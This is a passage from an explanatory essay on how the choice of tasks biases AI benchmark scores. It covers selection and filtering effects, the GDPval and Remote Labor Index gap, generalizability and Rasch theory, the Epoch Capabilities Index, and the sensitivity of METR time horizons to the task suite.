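The model scores about 75%, although its true score is 50%. An evaluator who treated the 100 tasks as a random sample would report a 95% interval from about 67% to 83%, which is well above the true score.

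A random sample of four tasks would also have a standard error of 25 points, or √(0.5 × 0.5/4). In that sense, the 100 chosen tasks give about as accurate an estimate as four random ones. More generally, the equivalent number of random tasks is about f / [(1 − f)ρ²].

In this example, even a correlation of 0.05 represents strong selection. A score of 75% means the benchmark contains 75 of the 5,000 tasks the model can solve and 25 of the 5,000 it can't. The developer was therefore three times as likely to pick a solvable task as an unsolvable one. Even if the model solved all 100 chosen tasks, the correlation would be only about 0.10, because the benchmark is only 1% of the domain.

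For a domain like programming, nobody can count the tasks and *f* is practically zero, so the ratio of three is easier to reason about than the correlation. This ratio triples the model's odds of success, which turns a true score of 50% into 75% and a true score of 20% into 43%. It also shows why a larger benchmark isn't necessarily better. If the developer picked 1,000 tasks with the same preference for solvable ones, the score would still be 75%, but the interval would shrink to between 72% and 78%.

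Evaluators can't calculate the correlation from a benchmark's scores, because it depends on the results for all the tasks left out. The correlation can also differ between models, so a selection rule can change their ranking as well as their scores.

### Filtering tasks against a model

Suppose that a developer has a large pool of candidate tasks. A model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its true score over the pool is 60%. The developer runs the model once on each task and keeps only the tasks it fails. This keeps 10% of the easier tasks and 70% of the harder ones, so easier tasks make up one eighth of the benchmark and harder tasks seven eighths. On a fresh run, the model's expected score is

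(1/8 × 0.90) + (7/8 × 0.30) = 0.375, or 37.5%.

Filtering has lowered the score by 22.5 points, and it can also create an illusion of progress. The model failed all of the remaining tasks on the run that the developer used for filtering, so its score would rise from 0% on that run to 37.5% on the next with no change in the model. The rise comes from tasks that the model sometimes solves but happened to fail on the first run. If the developer kept only tasks that the model failed twice, the expected score on a fresh run would be about 31%. Further rounds of filtering would bring it closer to 30% but never below.

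The effect on a second model depends on how similar its strengths are to the first model's. If the same tasks were easy and hard for both, the second model would also score 37.5%. If it were equally good over the whole pool but its easy tasks were unrelated to the first model's, the filter would remove its easy and hard tasks in equal proportions, and it would still score 60%. The benchmark would then show a lead of 22.5 points between two equally capable models. Real models tend to solve the same problems, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it still puts the model that the developer used as the filter at a disadvantage.

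The developer's first run over the whole pool gives an unbiased estimate of the 60%. Readers can't see that estimate if the developer publishes only the tasks it kept.

### Two benchmarks of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI models with professionals on paid computer work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. The same model completed 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

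| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nine large sectors of the US economy | 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork |
| Source of tasks | Professionals write them, based on their own work | Mostly finished projects bought from freelancers |
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, designs, video and audio |
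| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at release | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

To choose occupations, OpenAI's team started with the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it considered occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital and chose those with the highest total pay. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, and reviewers checked every task at least three times. The team chose occupations by a clear rule, but the professionals decided which tasks to write up within each one. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, regardless of how many people work in it.

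Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from projects that freelancers had already completed. They first removed Upwork categories that involve physical work, take a long time to show results, or can't easily be judged on a web-based platform, which left 43. They then advertised in each category and bought 550 projects for an average of $41 each. After review, and with some additions from outside Upwork, the benchmark had 240 projects in 23 of the original categories. Freelancers could sell only work they had kept and were allowed to share, and they may have offered their better pieces.

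The number of tasks doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5.5's 6.3% is 15 of 240 projects, and if those projects were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 10%. The gap isn't unique to GPT-5.5 either. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% on GDPval, and its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of work in each benchmark. Brand and Burnham note that the Remote Labor Index skews toward multimedia because evaluators had to be able to judge the output by looking or listening. This requirement excluded back-end programming, which is close to the software work that models do well. Choosing tasks that are easy to grade therefore seems to have lowered scores here, although it usually raises them when a program does the grading. GDPval has mostly research and writing tasks, which suit language models better.

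The longer projects in the Remote Labor Index are a less likely explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that take professionals longer. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

This finding also weakens one argument that the benchmark is representative. Mazeika and colleagues show that its projects take about as long as jobs in a random sample from Upwork. But by Meng's formula, selection biases a score only to the extent that it correlates with success. If project length has little to do with whether a model succeeds, matching lengths removes little of the bias. Matching the mix of skills and software would matter more.

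GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also grade work differently. GDPval's experts compare unlabeled pieces of work and say which is better, with ties counting in the model's favor. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators know which piece is the professional's, and they pass the model's work only if it is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. A single serious defect can therefore make a project fail. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, which was obviously fake only when compared with GPT-5.5's crude 3D model.

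Grading noise can't explain why GDPval's score is as high as 85%. Human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, but random choices would pull the score toward roughly 50%. The Remote Labor Index reports agreement above 94%, but almost every project fails, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of them.

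The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it to match human evaluators on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed. This more lenient grading raised the score by about 12 points on the same projects, while the gap between the two benchmarks is 79 points. The experiment suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than the grading, but it tested only one alternative grader. To determine how much of the gap comes from each, evaluators would have to grade both sets of tasks by both methods.

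The test conditions explain some of the remainder. In the first evaluations on the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour and little suitable software, which probably made them look weaker than they were. When GPT-5.5 was tested, it had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticize drafts. On GDPval, better prompting and a better scaffold raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points.

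The latest published scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't cover the same models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that OpenAI left GDPval out of its September 2026 launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 15.8%, in the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update of the Remote Labor Index.

Two newer evaluations define valuable work differently. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that basing a benchmark on shares of GDP is a mistake. They chose fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of one research organization, Epoch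 AI, and none met its standard for employees. Both results are compatible with the 84.9% on GDPval because the three evaluations use different tasks and standards of success.

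## Can a score generalize to tasks that nobody sampled at random?

The psychologist Jane Loevinger argued in 1965 that test theorists have no right to assume random sampling of test items. In a passage that Shavelson and Webb reproduce, she complained that experts nearly always select the items, so the items are not a random sample. More fundamentally, she argued that statisticians can sample at random only from a population that someone could in principle list or index, even if nobody could finish the list, and that unwritten test items have no such index. She concluded that theorists must treat every facet of a test as fixed.

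Someone could list all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and draw addition problems from the list at random, but nobody can list all hacking tasks this way. If Loevinger is right, an evaluator with 100 hacking tasks can put an interval around benchmark accuracy to account for luck between runs, but an interval for generalized accuracy would assume a random draw that never took place. An inability argument would then lose most of its statistical support, because it concerns tasks outside the benchmark.

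Her description fits AI benchmarks well, since only 7.0% of those Bean and colleagues reviewed relied on random sampling alone. McDonald also conjectures that people probably write their best test items first, and that later items are worse, belong less clearly to the domain and start to fall into subgroups. If so, the tasks a developer could still add to a benchmark differ from the ones already in it.

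### Could other tasks have taken their place?

Shavelson and Webb answer Loevinger with exchangeability, a concept from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Results on a series of tasks are exchangeable if reordering the tasks would not change the probability of any pattern of passes and failures. De Finetti proved that an infinite series of exchangeable results behaves like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. So an evaluator who judges the tested and untested tasks to be exchangeable can use the ordinary sampling formulas, even though nobody drew the tasks from an index.

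Shavelson and Webb suggest that many facets may count as random under De Finetti's standard of exchangeability. That seems too generous for AI benchmarks. An evaluator who knows that a benchmark contains only tasks a program can grade, and that companies train models on such tasks, should expect a higher pass rate on the benchmark than on the rest of the domain. The benchmark's tasks are therefore not exchangeable with the others. Exchangeability removes the need for Loevinger's index, but the evaluator still needs a reason to think that the missing tasks resemble the chosen ones.

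### The statistical span and the subject-matter span

The statisticians Cornfield and Tukey conceded much of Loevinger's point nine years before her article. In *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials* (1956), they derived general formulas for the expected mean squares that a G study relies on. The formulas require assumptions only about how the experimenter selected the conditions, not about how the things under study behave.

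*Two spans of the bridge of inference* (Jessica, 2024), a statistics blog post, quotes a passage in which Cornfield and Tukey divide an inference into two steps. Their example is a genetic experiment on fruit flies of one race. Statistics can support the geneticist's inference from the observed flies to that race. The geneticist will usually go further, "and often wisely", to the whole species or to all fruit flies, but only knowledge of biology supports this second step. Cornfield and Tukey compare the inference to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island, with a statistical span up to the island and a subject-matter span beyond it.

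A benchmark's standard error covers only the uncertainty in generalizing from its tasks to others that the same developers might have produced by the same procedure. To generalize from those tasks to the domain in the claim, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as a comparison of the benchmark's tasks with records of real attacks.

Researchers can also choose tasks that are closer to the ones they care about, even if they can get fewer of them. Suppose one evaluator uses 500 short puzzles from hacking competitions, another uses 60 reconstructions of real break-ins, and a model passes half of each set. If the tasks are independent, the standard errors are 2.2 percentage points for the puzzles and 6.5 for the reconstructions. But the reconstructions are much closer to real attacks. Cornfield and Tukey think it may often be worth accepting a weaker statistical inference from the sample to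 similar tasks in order to shorten the subject-matter inference from those tasks to the real ones, particularly when the subject-matter inference is the weak one.

One reader of the blog post doubts that the first span is ever purely statistical, because most analyses draw on knowledge of the subject. The objection is fair here, since an evaluator has to know something about hacking even to say which tasks "the same procedure" might have produced.

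Michael Kane, whose two-step argument Brennan used, addressed this problem in a 2002 article on estimating variance components without random sampling. In the invented example with 40 tasks, the step from the tested tasks to the domain had a coefficient of 0.87. If the tasks weren't drawn at random, that coefficient shows how well the models' averages would generalize to 40 more tasks that vary as these do. The scores don't show whether other tasks in the domain vary that way.

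### Clark on chosen words

Researchers who accept Loevinger's conclusion and treat the tasks as fixed may still draw conclusions about tasks beyond those they tested. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973, and it became known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Experimenters tested people on a few dozen chosen words and drew conclusions about the whole language, but their significance tests allowed only for differences between people.

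Suppose that people recognize nouns and verbs equally fast on average, but that individual words differ, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. An experimenter picks 20 of each. Chance in the choice of words alone will give the gap between the two sets' average times a standard deviation of about 13 milliseconds. With enough participants, the standard error from differences between people might be only 3 milliseconds, so any gap above about 6 would look significant. Around 65% of such experiments would report a difference between nouns and verbs that doesn't exist, instead of the intended 5%. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the false-alarm rate in extreme cases was at least ten times the intended rate, both for tests that ignored variation between words and for tests that ignored variation between people.

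If 30 models do worse on 20 chemistry questions than on 20 biology questions, chemistry may be harder for AI models, or these particular chemistry questions may just be harder than the biology ones. Testing another 30 models would not settle which explanation is right.

Clark's remedy was to count variation between stimuli as error. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) defend it by arguing that the space of possible words and sentences is too large to list, so researchers have to model words as random variables, just as they do participants. Loevinger shared this premise and concluded that sampling theory does not apply. But treating the tasks as fixed sets the uncertainty from the choice of tasks to zero, which is the least believable value for a claim about the domain. An interval that includes variation between tasks is better, although it can still miss the true value if the tasks were selected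 in a way that favors some results.

### One ability behind every task

Unlike Cornfield and Tukey's formulas, latent-trait models, also known as item response theory, require strong assumptions about how test-takers behave but almost none about how the tasks were selected. The main assumption is that a hidden quantity, ability, drives success on every task. If so, any tasks of known difficulty will measure ability.

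The simplest member is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. If model *m* has ability θₘ and task *t* has difficulty bₜ, the probability of a pass is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bₜ))

The log-odds of a pass, log[P/(1 − P)], equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, θₘ − bₜ. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore passes half the time.

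Take model A with an ability of 1 and model B with an ability of 0, and give them tasks of three difficulties:

| Task difficulty | A passes | B passes | Gap | When only one passes, odds that it is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 62% | 38% | 24 points | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 (hard) | 12% | 5% | 7 points | 2.7 to 1 |

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks, but the odds in the last column do not. The probability that A passes and B fails, divided by the probability that B passes and A fails, is

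e^(θ_A − b) / e^(θ_B − b) = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

The difficulty *b* cancels, so an evaluator can estimate the difference in ability between the two models from the number of tasks that each passed and the other failed, whatever mixture of easy and hard tasks the benchmark contains. *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, an account of Rasch measurement, sets this standard for mental tests, requiring the measure of a person's ability to be independent of the items used.

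The choice of tasks still affects precision. Only about 16 of 100 easy or hard tasks would separate A from B, compared with 53 of 100 medium ones. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a developer who can write 1,000 questions. Questions of similar difficulty measure models near that level well and other models badly, while a wide spread of difficulty covers more models but with more noise.

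Several assumptions carry the Rasch model's promise:

- A single ability accounts for the differences between models.
- Each task is equally difficult for every model, apart from the difference in ability. No model has seen the answer, and no task suits one company's models.
- Every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. If sharpness varies, the odds become e^(a(θ_A − θ_B)), where *a* is the task's slope, and the evaluator has to estimate the slopes too.
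- Once ability and difficulty are given, results on different tasks are independent. Task families violate this.

Comparing models that attempted different sets of tasks also requires accurate estimates of task difficulty on a common scale. An evaluator usually gets these estimates from models that attempted both sets.

If every assumption holds, the Rasch model lets evaluators compare AI models without a representative sample of tasks. But a model's ability score alone doesn't show what percentage of the domain's tasks it can do. Model A would pass 88% of tasks with a difficulty of −1 and 12% of tasks with a difficulty of 3. To say what share of real hacking tasks it can do, the evaluator has to know how difficult those tasks are, which again takes a representative sample or a judgment.

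Psychometricians disagree about whether such an ability exists apart from the tasks. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that latent-trait models are coherent only if the trait is real. They also argue that a model of differences between people does not establish what causes an individual's answers. Likewise, a single scale that fits many AI models well would describe how the models differ, but it would not show that each one uses a single ability to solve its tasks.

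McDonald treats an ability as what the items in a domain have in common, so the domain defines the ability. McDonald also offers a coefficient, omega, that requires the whole domain to fit a model with one common factor but does not require the tested items to represent the untested ones. A researcher can test whether the model fits the items in hand but has to assume that it fits the rest. On this account, latent-trait models need a domain but not a random sample of its items.

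### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known application to AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organization Epoch AI. Its purpose is to compare models that took different benchmarks, including models released years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which treats a whole benchmark as if it were one task:

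score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = 1 / (1 + e^−α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, and the common scale depends on overlaps in which benchmarks were used to test different models. If some models were tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and others on benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links all of them. The current version uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a Bayesian form of item response theory, according to its *Methodology*. Epoch AI scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

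Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, rather than drawing them at random. The lack of random sampling would hardly matter if one capability drove all the scores. Ho and colleagues write that capability "of course" does not reduce to a single number, but they chose that simplest version to see how well it worked.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained 81% of the variation between models on average. The index also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which come from a different set of tasks, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. But the data span several generations of models, and almost any measure that rises with general progress would do well over such a range. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were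 about 1 unit apart, so differences in particular strengths could matter much more for ranking the best models.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* denies that any existing measure of AI capability has such equal units. The gaps between ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed, and other curves could give the same ranking with different gaps.

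### When tasks favor some models

Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the reverse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimize their models for different kinds of work.

Such differences bring the sampling problem back. Suppose the domain is half coding and half image tasks. Model A passes 73% of the coding tasks and 27% of the image tasks, and model B does the opposite, so each passes 50% of the domain. On a benchmark with 80% coding tasks, A scores 64% and B scores 36%. For every task that only B passed, there would be about 2.7 that only A passed, and an evaluator who fitted a Rasch model would conclude that A's ability was higher by 1 unit, the same as the gap in the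 earlier table. A Rasch comparison cancels out task difficulty but not the mixture of skills, so adding ten thousand tasks in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

*Domain-specific ECI*, from Epoch AI, keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimates a model's capability from benchmarks in one field only. If a single capability were enough to explain a model's scores, the results would differ only by noise. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the choice of benchmarks can matter as much as a substantial advance in capability.

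A Rasch analyst and a generalizability theorist would treat such results differently. In *Generalizability Theory and Rasch Measurement*, Linacre (2001) lists a large residual error and a low coefficient as the signs of trouble in generalizability theory, and misfit as the sign in Rasch measurement, where it means that some of the data do not support measurement. Deleting the misfitting tasks produces a cleaner scale, but it may no longer cover the domain. For example, if image tasks fit badly in a benchmark that is mostly coding, deleting them makes A look even better.

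The alternative is to estimate more than one ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four, which it labels fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. It includes groups of people alongside AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and little better than chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and these models correctly on both benchmarks.

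The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a single index did. Some of that advantage must come from the contrast between people and machines, so it doesn't show how many abilities are needed to compare AI models with one another. The data were also too sparse to settle what the four abilities are, with scores for only 6% of the combinations. Repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Fits with three axes still differed from one another.

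Each additional axis also requires sampling enough benchmarks to measure it. No current frontier model had been tested on any of the eight benchmarks that most clearly define the legacy question-answering axis, so these models' positions on it come mostly from the added assumptions.

### Task difficulty as a random effect

Mixed models, which NIST and Hardy and colleagues use, combine the latent-trait and sampling approaches. The log-odds of a pass become

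θₘ − bₜ + cₘₜ

where cₘₜ is the model-by-task effect. The Rasch model sets this effect to zero and estimates a separate fixed difficulty for every task. A mixed model can instead treat the difficulties as draws from a distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates from the tasks in the benchmark, and do the same for the model-by-task effects. Evaluators thus keep the S-shaped curve and also count the variation between tasks as error, as Clark wanted.

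Generalized accuracy is the average pass probability over the whole distribution of tasks. Suppose a model's ability is 1 and task difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, with no model-by-task effect. The model passes a task of average difficulty 73% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is about 65%. Pass probability levels off as it nears 100%, so it falls more on hard tasks than it rises on easy ones.

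The 65% is correct only if the untested tasks have the same distribution of difficulty as the tested ones. If they are one unit harder on average, the model passes 50% of them, and the benchmark scores would not reveal the difference. The random effect is therefore a way to write down the assumption of exchangeability so that other people can see and dispute it.

Evaluators can weaken the assumption by including the kind of task in the statistical model, so that tasks have to be exchangeable only with others of their kind. Another reader of the blog post on Cornfield and Tukey recommends this approach, called poststratification, for generalizing from experiments. In the example with coding and image tasks, the evaluator would estimate A's accuracy separately for each kind, weight the two equally, and get the correct 50%. This works only if the benchmark includes some tasks of every important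 kind and the evaluator knows how common each kind is in the domain.

### The theory behind a plain percentage

It would be natural to conclude that latent-trait models carry theoretical baggage and simple percentages do not. Jo and Wilson reject this. An evaluator who reports average accuracy has adopted classical test theory, in which errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with the true score. Jo and Wilson think this theory is wrong for language models, because the wording of a question shifts a model's chance of success in a systematic way. They write the result on question *i* as

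result = θᵢ + s(wording) + error

and the full version has further terms for settings such as temperature and for the surrounding context. With only one wording, no amount of data can separate the first two terms. If true accuracy were five points higher and the effect of the wording five points lower, the expected results would be exactly the same.

Jo and Wilson are less worried about the choice of questions. They reason that one can always define the space of questions so that the benchmark's questions are independent draws from it. This meets Loevinger's objection by definition, but the space then contains whatever questions this developer was likely to write. That space is Cornfield and Tukey's island, and a further inference is needed to get from it to the domain people care about.

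One proposed way to handle differences in wording is to generate many natural variants of each question and average over them. This method makes its own sampling assumption, which is that the variants represent how people would actually phrase the question and that the effects of phrasing average out to zero across them.

The paper estimates accuracy and ability with separate methods that treat the choice of tasks in opposite ways. For accuracy, it resamples whole questions with all their variants, so that the interval reflects the variation between questions. For ability, it uses an adaptive test, which follows each answer with the question that would be most informative about the model's ability, usually one the model has a roughly even chance of passing. Choosing questions this way would make a plain average a poor estimate of accuracy, but under item response theory it reduces the number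 of questions needed. The adaptive test reached comparable standard errors with only 4% to 27% of the questions.

Accuracy and ability scores mostly ranked the seven small models in the same order, but the gaps between models differed. On a test of recognizing sarcasm, one Qwen model came first on both, but its lead was much larger in ability than in accuracy because it did well on the harder questions.

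Jo and Wilson acknowledge that the adaptive test depends on stronger assumptions. The response curve must have the right shape, and the evaluator must already know the difficulty of every question from other models' results. Those difficulties may be wrong for a new model that trained on similar questions.

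## How much do estimates of AI time horizons depend on the tasks used?

Latent-trait models place AI models on a scale with no natural unit. METR's time horizon instead uses human completion time, which is how long a task takes a person. A model's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person, according to METR.

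Nguyen and Fithian say that METR's chart of horizons against release dates has encouraged calls for a slowdown in AI development. Because horizons are expressed in hours and minutes, which anyone can understand, it is easy to forget that they depend on the tasks used to estimate them as much as any other score does.

### From human times to a horizon

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the models. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable timings, so METR relied on experts' estimates for those tasks.

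METR times people who are new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

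P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. For each model separately, METR finds the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely. METR's square-root weighting makes a family of 16 tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. The horizon for any other success rate *q* follows from the same two numbers:

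*q*-horizon = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

In March 2026, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Together these imply a slope of about 0.6, which gives the following predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
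| 30 hours | 37% |

No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so the data do not show how the curve continues beyond that point. The curve is also shallow, so small changes in success rates, which a different choice of tasks can easily cause, produce large changes in the horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, the same slope would have put its horizon at almost 24 hours.

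### What the bootstrap covers

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, a method that imitates sampling from the whole domain by resampling the data in hand. For each model, METR repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw task families at random from those in the suite, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others drop out.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
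3. Within each chosen task, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights and fit the curve again.

The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. In generalizability theory terms, METR treats task families, tasks and runs as random facets and everything else as fixed. The interval therefore indicates how much the horizon might have differed if METR had written other task families of the same kinds.

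The bootstrap can't show how the estimate would change with other kinds of task. Resampling can repeat or drop a task family, but it can't add one that METR never wrote, such as a three-week project or a job that involves negotiating with a client. Every round also uses the same human completion times, including any errors in them, and the same scaffold and curve shape.

Because METR resamples separately for each model, the intervals are also a poor guide to comparisons between models that attempted the same tasks.

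### The same models on a larger set of tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its first task suite with a larger one and retested many of the same models. This was close to a natural experiment on the effect of task choice. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. Some of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

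| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

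The time horizon of Opus 4.5 was 54 times as long as that of the earlier GPT-4 on the old tasks and 91 times as long on the new ones, although neither model had changed.

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but this seems to have mattered less. For o3, the new tasks alone raised the horizon from 94 to 116 minutes, and the new software then raised it to 119. METR ran the earlier GPT-4 on the old software both times, so the software change can't explain that model's 35% fall. Chance differences between runs are harder to rule out. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software, its horizon came out a third longer than with the old software, though a paired test found no significant difference in its scores. Part of GPT-5's 55% rise could be noise of this kind.

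Since older models fell and newer ones rose, the trend became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, old tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

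The top row barely changes partly because METR had no new estimates for models from before 2023 and reused the old ones. The old and new figures are also based on slightly different sets of models.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of changing the task pool without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better and accepts that the suite estimates a slightly different quantity. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the release, treated the faster estimates as its most relevant news and put the new pace at about tenfold a year. But the old tasks had already given roughly tenfold growth for models since 2024. The further increase to 17-fold came mainly from the new tasks and new runs of existing models.

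METR points out that the new horizons mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, but the overlap between the two task suites weakens this support. The intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, about 100 of them unchanged. METR makes the same point about the doubling time. The larger suite did make estimates of the longest horizons more precise. The upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon, even though METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

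### Twelve hours or seven?

In March 2026, after correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, METR examined how much its results depended on the choices behind them. It concluded that the largest source of uncertainty was the distribution of tasks. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kind of task that happens to be common at a given length strongly influences the result. The resulting error is often a factor of two in either direction.

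A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a model passes half of the 31 longest tasks, its success rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points due to chance in which tasks were chosen. With a slope of 0.6, a change of 9 points moves the horizon by a factor of about 1.8. The shorter tasks also affect the curve, but they provide little information about where a strong model starts to fail.

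Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive of the models because it was closest to the end of the task suite:

| Analysis of the same runs | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | About 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
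| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR has published 34 of the tasks in its suite and kept the rest private. Leaving out the public tasks usually changes a model's time horizon by only 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR attributes this drop to the model's results on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The suite includes five RE-Bench tasks, all public. Opus 4.6 passed three of the five on every run and a fourth on 86% of runs, while Opus 4.5 had passed those four between 0% and 50% of the time. The drop could also mean that Opus 4.6 had trained on the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no memorization.

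RE-Bench tasks involve optimizing something, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. So the improvement is probably real, but limited to one kind of work. Whether 12 hours or 7 is the better estimate depends on how common optimization is in the domain the reader has in mind, and METR's runs can't measure that.

Counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass shortens the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it can only improve the model's record. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% later. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which also nearly doubles the 80% horizon to over two hours. METR (2026) lists a related limitation of the metric, which is that better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon because the curve has only two parameters. The 50% and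 80% horizons are therefore not independent measurements.

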